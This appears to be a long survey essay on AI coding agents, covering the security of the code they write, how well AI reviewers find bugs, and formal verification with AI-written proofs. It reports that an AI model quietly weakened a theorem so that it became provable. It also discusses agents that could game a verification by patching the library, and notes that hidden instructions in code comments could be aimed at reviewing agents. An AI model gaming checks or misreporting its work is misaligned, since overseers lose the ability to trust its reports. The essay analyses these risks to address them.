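Neither benchmark can show whether people would do better than agents. Both include only places where people had already written a vulnerability, so the original human code would score zero for security on every task. An agent that made the same mistake three times out of four would score higher. That wouldn't show that agents are better than people, because the benchmarks leave out the places where the human code was secure and an agent might have introduced a vulnerability. A fair comparison would give the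 same tasks to agents and to programmers who hadn't seen them before.

### Comparisons in public repositories

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 changes by AI agents with 2,275 by people, all accepted by popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to have introduced bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

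This is reassuring about accepted changes, but agents and people did different work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, where mistakes are probably less likely. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 23 percent of agents' changes that the projects rejected.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that changes made with AI were smaller and more localized than human ones, but needed more modification afterwards. Differences in security between the two depended on the programming language. Developers modify code to extend it as well as to repair it, so the amount of later modification is weaker evidence about bugs than a count of bugs would be.

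Studies that compare AI-written code with human-written code first have to work out who wrote what. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods and found 850,157 changes by Claude Code in a large archive of repositories. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent. A study that used only that search and counted everything else as human would put most of Claude Code's work in the human group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

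*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined existing detectors of AI-written text to guess from the style of code whether a person or an AI wrote it. It attributed more than 75 percent of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people. Those it attributed to AI were about as severe, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 7.1. But the combined detector was right only 72 percent of the time on a test set with equal amounts of human and AI code, and its published error rates imply that it labels about 29 percent of human code as AI-written. In the projects studied, it put the AI share of Java files at 25 percent, a result it might give even if people had written all of them. Its attributions therefore do little to show whether people or AI write safer code.

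### Why the results differ

The same agent can write secure or insecure code depending on the code around its task. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill it in. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91 percent of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42 percent when it was insecure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points.

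Agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code they had written, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9 percent of the time. When asked instead why they had written it that way, they said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Agents that extend an old project usually have flawed code beside them to copy, but the agents that rebuilt the Linux utilities started with empty files.

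How well a model does also depends on its instructions. Wu and colleagues repeated their benchmark with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, and two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. Shafique and colleagues went much further, and their results show what can be achieved with written rules for secure C, repeated security audits and experienced people to settle questions. The main results of Wu and colleagues instead show what happens when a user asks only for working software.

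The percentages can't be compared directly because the studies measure such different things. Sun and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the project compiled and a known attack failed. Chen and colleagues also required the program to pass the project's functional tests and a security scan, so an agent could score much lower on their benchmark with code of the same quality. Fuzzing for crashes would not detect a server that returns `/etc/passwd` on request, because returning the file doesn't crash the server.

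Opus 4.8 may also have seen the original Linux utilities in training, since their source code has been public for years, and this could have affected the results. Shafique and colleagues compared the two versions and saw no noticeable similarities, but a model could have learned useful things about a program, such as which inputs tend to break it, without reproducing its code. If that helped, agents might do worse on a program unlike any public code.

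Models can also bring back old bugs by reproducing code from memory. Wu and colleagues found that in failed attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 had the most word-for-word copies of any model. In one task, from the image library libheif, five models wrote a loop that stopped safely when a list was empty. GPT-5.6 Sol's code had the same form as the vulnerable original. It read the first item without checking that there was one, and crashed.

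## Can AI reviewers find the bugs that people miss?

Experienced programmers who read a small program carefully typically find about half of its bugs. They may miss the rest because source code doesn't show everything a program will do. They may also miss bugs because they get tired, trust familiar names and don't know every library. AI models can read far more code than a person can, so their results help to separate these explanations.

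In 2026, models found serious bugs that expert reviewers and fuzzers had missed for decades, so the limits of human readers were clearly one reason the bugs had survived. But in the best-documented cases the models ran the programs as well as reading the code, and in the largest test so far they missed most of the bugs that developers later fixed.

### Old bugs in well-tested code

By March 2026, Anthropic had used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find high-severity vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) in open-source projects that had been fuzzed for years. Some of them were decades old. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity.

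A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found a bug that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library. OpenBSD is known mainly for its security, and FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the method:

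1. The model ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs.
2. Separate copies of the model each start from a different file. Each copy has the source code and a working program, on a machine cut off from the internet.
3. The copy reads the code and works out where it might fail. It then runs the program to check, and repeats this as often as it needs to.
4. It reports a bug with steps to reproduce it, or reports that it found none.
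5. Another copy judges whether the bug is real and important.

Years of fuzzing missed the FFmpeg bug because it does harm only when a counter reaches a value that ordinary video never comes near. As with the binary search, coverage feedback would not have led a fuzzer to the bug. A reader can find it by noticing that two parts of the program store the same number in different sizes and working out that the two stored values will eventually differ.

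Carlini and colleagues found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug in a run that cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. They made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

### Reading alone and reading that leads to a run

All these searches depended at least partly on running the program. A fuzzer tries millions of inputs without predicting what they will do, whereas the model reads the code first and builds a few inputs to test specific guesses about bugs. Running the program on those inputs then rules out the wrong guesses. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them automatically. They used Opus 4.6 to find the 112 Firefox bugs they reported to Mozilla, which accepted all of them.

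Two scans of curl give some idea of what reading can do by itself. Curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with about 176,000 lines of C and, by its developers' count, more than 20 billion installations. It was a hard target because its developers had fuzzed it for years, and other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred bug fixes. The first scan, with Mythos, relied on reading, according to the method note that curl's lead developer quotes (Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The second came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and its findings arrived with reproducers, which are scripts or programs that trigger the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the curl team's verdicts:

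| | May 2026, reading only | November 2026, with reproducers |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 4 |

The May scan, which only read the code, did better than the table suggests, because it also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false alarms. The two scans may have used different models, and curl's team had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the difference between the scans' results doesn't measure the value of running the code.

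In both scans, the models usually described the code's behaviour correctly but misjudged whether it mattered. The three false alarms in May concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. A reproducer can't settle such cases because it only proves that the program behaves a certain way. Whether that behaviour is wrong depends on the specification and on how people use the program. Memory errors are easier to judge because no reasonable specification allows them, so a sanitizer can act as the test oracle.

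Stenberg concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was primarily marketing. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time and included a reproducer that Stenberg called awesome.

Language models can also set up a fuzzer, which then finds bugs by running the program. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) describes Germinator, which applies this approach to compilers. It found 88 bugs, while existing fuzzers found 16. Developers had confirmed 40 of the 88 when the paper was written.

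### How many of the reports are right?

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. The other 31,590 may include a larger share of mistakes, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The 94.2 percent also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

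Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them. That number will rise because patches take time, but a patch is better evidence that a finding mattered to somebody than a report is.

The models are much less reliable at judging how serious a bug is than at judging whether it is real. By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two categories, and the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings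 at the time, while its public ledger showed 202.

The curl results fit this pattern. The curl team accepted only 11 percent of the November claims as vulnerabilities, but 41 of the 45 claims (91 percent) pointed to a real bug, close to the security firms' 94 percent.

AI-written reports used to be much worse. The curl project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because it was getting too many junk reports. By April the junk had stopped, and 15 to 16 percent of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI (Stenberg 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Developers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

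Giving a model more of the specification seems to help. Before scanning 230 of its repositories with Mythos 5 in August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation asked projects to write down what they trust, what they leave to the people who run the software, and what is out of scope. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports few false alarms but gives no counts. Scans that used these descriptions also cost about a fifth less, because the model did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions.

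### Predicting what a program will print

A narrower test of reading is to give a model a short function and an input, and ask for the output. CRUXEval, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues published in 2024, does this with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4 got 81 percent right when it reasoned step by step, while Code Llama 34B, an open model, got 46 percent. Both models are obsolete, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

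Long program runs are harder to predict because errors accumulate. A reader who gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, has about a 37 percent chance of tracing a thousand steps without a mistake. A processor executes that many steps in a fraction of a second, so a coding agent that needs an exact output can run the program.

Finding a bug often takes much less simulation than predicting a program's output. For example, a reviewer can see the overflow in binary search without calculating any midpoints. A model could therefore be poor at predicting outputs and still be a useful reviewer.

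### How many bugs do AI reviewers miss?

To measure how many bugs an AI reviewer misses, researchers need code whose bugs are already known. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on C++ code changes that had caused financial losses at a short-video service. Its best system, built on open models from 2024, identified the costly bug in 42 percent of the changes, but about 91 percent of its comments were false alarms or irrelevant.

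Using another copy of the largest model to filter its comments cut false alarms from 88 to 75 percent, but it also cut the share of costly bugs found from 31 to 20 percent.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whole projects. They took 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025, and collected 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent asked to audit an entire project in one session found less than 1 percent of these bugs. Splitting each project into small groups of files, with a separate session for each group, raised the share roughly tenfold.

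GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort did best, finding 20.8 percent of the bugs for $1,185. Only 6.7 percent of the 8,285 problems it reported matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, but most of the rest were probably real. AI judges, who had to write a demonstration of each bug, considered 85 percent of a sample of the models' findings valid, and a person who graded some of them largely agreed. But checking all the reports would cost much more than the $1,185 spent producing them. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about eight months of full-time work.

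The models and the maintainers found different kinds of bug:

| | Agents' findings | Maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Missing code for a kind of input the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Appears only in a particular environment | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Visible only by looking at the output | 0.7% | 3.8% |

A wrong comparison is usually visible in a single line. A missing case is harder to notice because there is no faulty line to read, and an environment problem may not be in the source code. The agents could run code but mainly read it, so the results support the view that reading has limits of its own. Paina and colleagues suggest that agents might find more of the bugs that maintainers fix if they used the software as its users do.

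The models also found many bugs that people miss, but these often didn't need urgent fixes. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade at the maintainers' current pace. Stenberg likewise noticed that AI tools tend to find problems in curl that no user ever ran into.

The 20.8 percent isn't comparable to the half that people find in experiments, because those people read a few hundred lines with a specification, while PROBE's projects average 57,000 lines. PROBE's reference list also contains mistakes, and a manual check rejected 12 of 100 entries. The benchmark didn't include the strongest models now available, which may do better.

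### Do models miss the same bugs?

Adding more reviewers helps less if they all make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers make mistakes independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification, for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students wrote 27 versions without consulting each other, and the researchers ran each one on a million inputs.

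The versions were individually good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 percent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 at these failure rates. Some parts of the problem were hard, and students got them wrong in similar ways without copying each other. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer has rounded the numbers.

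PROBE found something similar among AI reviewers. A single run of the model Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9 percent of the known bugs on average. Five runs together found 26.7 percent, but would have found 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58 percent, if they had been independent.

Adding a different model helps less than one might hope. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared the results with those of other models. Another model found a bug 87 percent of the time when all nine runs had found it, but only 5 percent of the time when none had. This is partly because some bugs are harder to find than others, but differences in difficulty also produced the shared failures in 1986. If nine reviews by one model have found no bugs, a tenth by another company's model is therefore unlikely to catch much of what remains.

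PROBE measures agreement between reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Sun and colleagues came closer by having agents review their own insecure code, and the agents missed about three in ten of the vulnerabilities. To find out whether a model is especially likely to miss its own errors, researchers would have to compare its reviews of its own code with other models' reviews of the same code.

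Blind spots can also come from shared documents, such as the checklist that agents used both to write and to audit `make`. A more independent reviewer may need a different source of information as well as a different model.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. It reports no new experiment. It argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people, that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance and can't keep up, and that the remaining benefit of human review no longer justifies its cost.

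The claim that agents find defects as well as people do has the weakest support. Monperrus cites CodeReviewer, a 2022 system, as evidence that AI comments match those of trained reviewers. When Lu and colleagues tried CodeReviewer on their costly changes, it found none of the bugs. Monperrus also cites high scores on SWE-bench, but those tasks start from a description of the bug, and fixing a reported bug is easier than noticing an unreported one. The searches of OpenBSD and Firefox are better evidence, because agents found bugs that generations of reviewers had missed.

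Monperrus's argument about human review is better supported. Few of the review comments studied at Microsoft concerned defects, and a person who approves a long AI-written change because it looks right and the tests pass adds little. The volume problem is also real. But AI review has so far created work for people as well as saving it. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many vulnerabilities it can report, and curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. They also use AI tools alongside human reviewers to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says that the tools "don't replace us".

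The argument about costs assumes that people would catch few defects that agents miss. PROBE casts doubt on this assumption, because its agents missed about four-fifths of the bugs that maintainers fixed. The result doesn't refute the assumption, because maintainers also learn of bugs from users and failures, and a human reviewer reading the code might have missed the same ones. A fair test would give people and agents the same changes before anyone knew which contained bugs.

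In PROBE, only 57 percent of the findings from one run of GPT-5.6 Luna appeared in another. This conflicts with another of Monperrus's claims, that agents' reviews are deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. If a team runs one review and it finds nothing, another run may still find bugs.

The paper acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. It proposes using specialized security models and requiring several independent agents to agree. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a name, a problem that human reviewers don't face and that nobody has fully solved.

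*The End of Code Review* proposes keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and whenever an agent reports that it is unsure. This works only if someone can tell which changes are risky. If an agent makes that decision, the same gap in knowledge that causes it to miss a bug may also make the change look routine, and then no person will review the change.

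## Does a mathematical proof settle what a program does?

Reviewers overlook cases, and testers learn only about the inputs they tried. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification written in logic, and the proof applies to every input the specification covers. People who have attacked verified programs have found few bugs in the proved parts and more in the specifications and the surrounding unproved code.

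### What a proof covers

The corrected midpoint in binary search, `low + (high - low) / 2`, is short enough to prove correct here. Suppose that 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high` ≤ 2³¹ − 1. The claim is that nothing overflows and that the result lies between `low` and `high`.

1. `high - low` is between 0 and 2³¹ − 1, so it fits in an `int`.
2. Half of that, rounded down, is between 0 and `high - low`.
3. Adding it to `low` gives a number between `low` and `high`, which also fits.

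These three steps cover about 2.3 billion billion pairs of values. The faulty version, `(low + high) / 2`, can't be proved correct, because a proof would have to show that `low + high` always fits in an `int`, and sometimes it doesn't.

A proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, is a program that accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It would have rejected Jon Bentley's proof of the faulty version if integers were modeled as 32-bit, but accepted it if they were modeled as having no upper limit. Even with the accepted proof, a search of 1.1 billion bytes would still have crashed.

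Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the checker only has to check a proof that somebody else has found about one program. Finding the proof used to be the part that took the most work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took roughly twenty person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). AI models can now write many such proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if the models make things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand.

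In the notation of Sion and April, a proof establishes P ⊨ S for a model of the program and its surroundings. It leaves open

- whether the specification captures what people want
- whether the real processor, operating system, libraries and users behave as the model assumes
- whether the checker accepts only valid proofs
- whether the code outside the proof works.

### A parser that rejects everything

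A parser turns text or bytes into structured data. Parsers are good candidates for proofs because attackers can send them any input. In August 2026 Runtime Verification, a company that writes such proofs, announced one for the parser in Android's Binder driver, which runs on three billion devices. The proof shows that no input from a user's program can make the parser panic, which means stopping with a fatal error.

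Consider a much simpler parser, which reads a date and returns either the date or an error. The specification requires it to return one or the other for every possible text, without crashing or hanging. This program meets it:

```
parse(text):
    return error
```

The proof is trivial, and the parser is useless. The parser exploits its specification just as GenProg's sorting program did by returning an empty list. A person who tried one real date would notice the problem immediately, but an automatic search that checked only whether the proof succeeded would accept the parser.

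A round-trip property rules this parser out. Suppose that `print` writes 5 December 2026 as `2026-12-05`. The new requirement is that, for every date d,

parse(print(d)) = d

The parser now has to accept `2026-12-05`. But `print` never writes `2026-13-45`, so the parser must return something for that text, but any result is allowed. It could turn every malformed date into 1 January 1970.

To prevent this, the specification can also require that if `parse` accepts a text and returns d, then `print(d)` is exactly that text. Together, the requirements determine `parse` completely for any given `print`. They may be too strict, since `parse` must then reject `2026-12-5`, which some users will type.

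The requirements so far don't determine what `print` writes. Suppose `print` and the parser both put the day before the month. They write 5 December as `2026-05-12` and read it back correctly, so every requirement holds. But if the program opens a file from elsewhere that gives 5 December as `2026-12-05`, it reads the date as 12 May. To rule this out, the specification needs an independent description of the date format that both functions must follow. Even then, it would set no time limit, so it would allow a parser that takes a year to answer.

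### Bugs that a proof attempt exposed

People often find bugs before they finish a proof, because they have to explain why each step works. Stijn de Gouw and colleagues found one in Java's standard library while trying to verify TimSort, the method Java uses to sort lists of objects (*OpenJDK's java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, 2015).

TimSort looks for stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. While runs wait to be merged, the program keeps their lengths in an array of fixed size. Its designers chose the size by assuming that each waiting run is longer than the next one, and longer than the next two put together. Under this assumption, the lengths grow so quickly from the last waiting run to the first that only a few dozen runs can be waiting at once.

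After adding a run, the program merges runs until this rule holds again. But it checked the rule only near the end of the queue, and that isn't always enough:

| What happens | Lengths of waiting runs |
|---|---|
| The rule holds everywhere | 120, 80, 25, 20 |
| A run of 30 arrives | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 |
| 25 is less than 20 + 30, so the program merges 25 with 20 | 120, 80, 45, 30 |
| 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, so the program stops | 120, 80, 45, 30 |

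The rule now fails at the front, because 120 is less than 80 + 45. If this happens often enough, more runs are waiting than the array can hold, and the program crashes. De Gouw and colleagues found the bug when they couldn't prove that the rule held after every merge. They then built a list of about 67 million elements that crashed Java. Like the midpoint bug, it had gone unnoticed through years of tests and daily use because almost nobody supplies such a list.

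They added the missing check and used KeY, a verification tool for Java, to prove that the repaired version did not have the bug. Java's maintainers enlarged the array instead. In 2018 Nicolas Auger and colleagues showed that the larger array was still too small.

A proof attempt can expose mistakes even before there is any code. Developers of the Monad blockchain had only a written design for the rules meant to ensure that accounts can pay their fees when they started modelling it in Rocq. Within a few weeks, they found a bug in the design, according to category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. Their first proof was about the model, and they later proved that the C++ function that performs the checks is equivalent to the model.

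### Bugs outside the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs that proofs had missed in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several machines cooperate over a network. They reviewed and tested the systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers.

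Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, although such mistakes are common in unverified distributed systems. They also built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

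The pattern was similar when a researcher fuzzed lean-zip in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written this implementation of the zlib compression format and verified it in Lean. One of its main theorems is a round trip, which guarantees that decompressing the program's own output restores the original data, for any data under a gigabyte. (By itself, the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, but the project has other proofs about the stages of compression.)

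kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes removing the theorems and documentation, so as not to reveal that the code was verified, and giving the rest to a Claude agent with several fuzzers and sanitizers. About 106 million runs over 19 hours turned up no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It was an overflow much like the one in binary search. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum then wrapped round to 23, so the runtime allocated 23 bytes and tried to read an enormous amount of data into them.

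The other bug was in lean-zip's archive header parser, which had no proofs. The parser used the size given in the header without checking it, requested several exabytes of memory and crashed.

Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, so some of the credit for the verified code's clean result belongs to the language. But other verified programs have also done well. kirancodes recalls that Csmith, a generator of random C programs, found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimizations. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker for use inside the Linux kernel and reports that fuzzing it with about 64 million altered certificates caused no crashes, hangs or sanitizer warnings. The fuzzing was meant to test the proof's assumptions, such as that a real compiler and real memory behave as they do in the model.

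### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

A much larger project tried to bring such proofs to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced on 22 October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal methods. Lim and colleagues, who study fuzzing and verification at the National University of Singapore, explain the method:

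1. Start with a fuzz harness, a small program that passes a fuzzer's input to a library. The project used 239 existing harnesses, so nobody had to write new specifications.
2. Compile the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, switch on sanitizers so that memory errors and undefined behaviour cause a crash.
3. Combine that program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generate the theorem that it never crashes.
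4. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, and have Rocq check it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the theorem is for the patched program.

Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB, of which there are more than 10^150,000,000. For all of them, the program must finish normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it arranges memory. Some harnesses also check that decompressing compressed data restores the original, and their proofs cover that too.

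The agents found hundreds of bugs, including some that need an input of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. Rocq checks the proofs, so people need to read only the theorems and the harnesses. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

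Letting an agent patch the program it is supposed to verify creates a loophole, since the agent could produce a library that rejects every input. The project penalized patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change.

Because the proofs concern machine code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But they apply only to that build, and only to single-threaded programs. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux.

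Lim and colleagues have a more basic objection. A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in one fixed order, while other programs may call them in any permitted order. Their example is an invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream on the fuzzer's input, reads from it once and closes it, and never crashes. Another program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice. After the first read, only 24 bytes are left, but the library checks the second request against the stream's total size instead of the bytes remaining, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof that the harness never crashes is valid, but the library still has a memory error that any ordinary user could trigger.

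Across 29 of the verified libraries, the harnesses mentioned only 22.1 percent of the available functions on average. For pupnp, a networking library, the figure was 0.8 percent. Lim and colleagues used agents to build broader harnesses, which turn the input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. The new harnesses cover 89.3 percent of the functions on average, and fuzzing with them revealed new bugs.

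The broader theorems will be harder to prove because they cover call sequences of any length. A proof can follow one fixed sequence from start to finish, but for sequences of any length it needs an invariant, a statement that stays true after every permitted call. In the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data, and the faulty check breaks it. Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

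### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

An AI model that writes the theorem as well as the proof can make the theorem easier to prove without reporting the change. In an example from *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated claim became provable.

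If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, proving it establishes nothing about what the program does. For example, a theorem that begins "if the input list is both empty and non-empty" holds for any code. A proof checker will still accept the proof, so someone has to confirm that the assumptions can be true together.

A model of a program can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe etcd's version of Raft, a method for keeping several machines in agreement, it essentially reproduced the general description from the original Raft paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. On the researchers' benchmark, leading AI models' descriptions were nearly always valid in form but matched the real code only about 46 percent of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise this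 work takes, but the Raft example supports their point.

Bugs in proof checkers are far less common than every other way in which verified code goes wrong, according to the newsletter Computer Things. One near miss in September 2026 involved a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large starting position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recounts how researchers used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines.

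The trick used an optional command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, not a flaw in the small core of Lean that checks proofs. Lean lists this reliance among the proof's assumptions on request. Such lists are worth reading. When the Ethereum Foundation examined the Lean proofs for SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, the assumptions included the consistency of the machine's memory and the correctness of some lookup tables.

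### One prompt, one misunderstanding

Verification can catch a misunderstanding when two people work independently, one writing the specification and the other the program. Suppose any reader of a request has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding one requirement. Exactly one of the two people gets it wrong 18 percent of the time, and then the proof fails and somebody investigates. Both get it wrong only 1 percent of the time. If an AI model reads the request once and derives both the specification and the program from that reading, both are wrong 10 percent of the time, and the proof can succeed in all of those cases.

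Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that 1 percent is too optimistic, because separate people tend to misunderstand the same things, but the direction of the effect is clear. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (muratbuffalo, 2026) argues that this loss of redundancy makes "correct by construction" a dangerous misnomer. The proof can still catch coding errors, such as an overflow, but it is no longer much of a check on the specification.

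For example, someone might ask for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that appears more than once. If a model chooses the meaning the person didn't intend, it can prove its program correct under that meaning and still deliver the wrong program.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses this example to argue for translating what users want into specifications that a machine can check, and then checking those specifications with the users. These can be a few tests, a full logical specification or something in between. Since only the user knows what they meant, Lahiri proposes judging a specification by whether it accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones.

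Before any program exists, examples of correct results can be used to test whether a specification accepts right results and rejects wrong ones. A program that finds the numbers two lists have in common should return 2, 3 when given 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. Reviewers had approved a GPT-4 specification which said that every number in the result must be in both lists and that none may appear twice. It correctly accepts 2, 3, but it also accepts an empty list, so it is too weak. Requiring a number to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists fixes this. That version still accepts 3, 2, so someone has to decide whether the order matters.

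Weak specifications are common even in research material. Proofs and Intuitions (2026), a blog by verification researchers, reports that 10 percent of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code turned out to be too weak when tested on generated examples.

TiCoder, one of the tools Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user about them. For the common-numbers task, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the candidates that keep repeated numbers. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it.

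PICK, from researchers at Brown University, applies a similar idea to specifications. An AI model first turns a description into four candidate specifications. PICK then finds where they differ and shows the user concrete cases, two at a time, to accept or reject. It eliminates a candidate after two answers against it, and selects one only if at least one accepted case supports it. If all four fail, PICK selects none.

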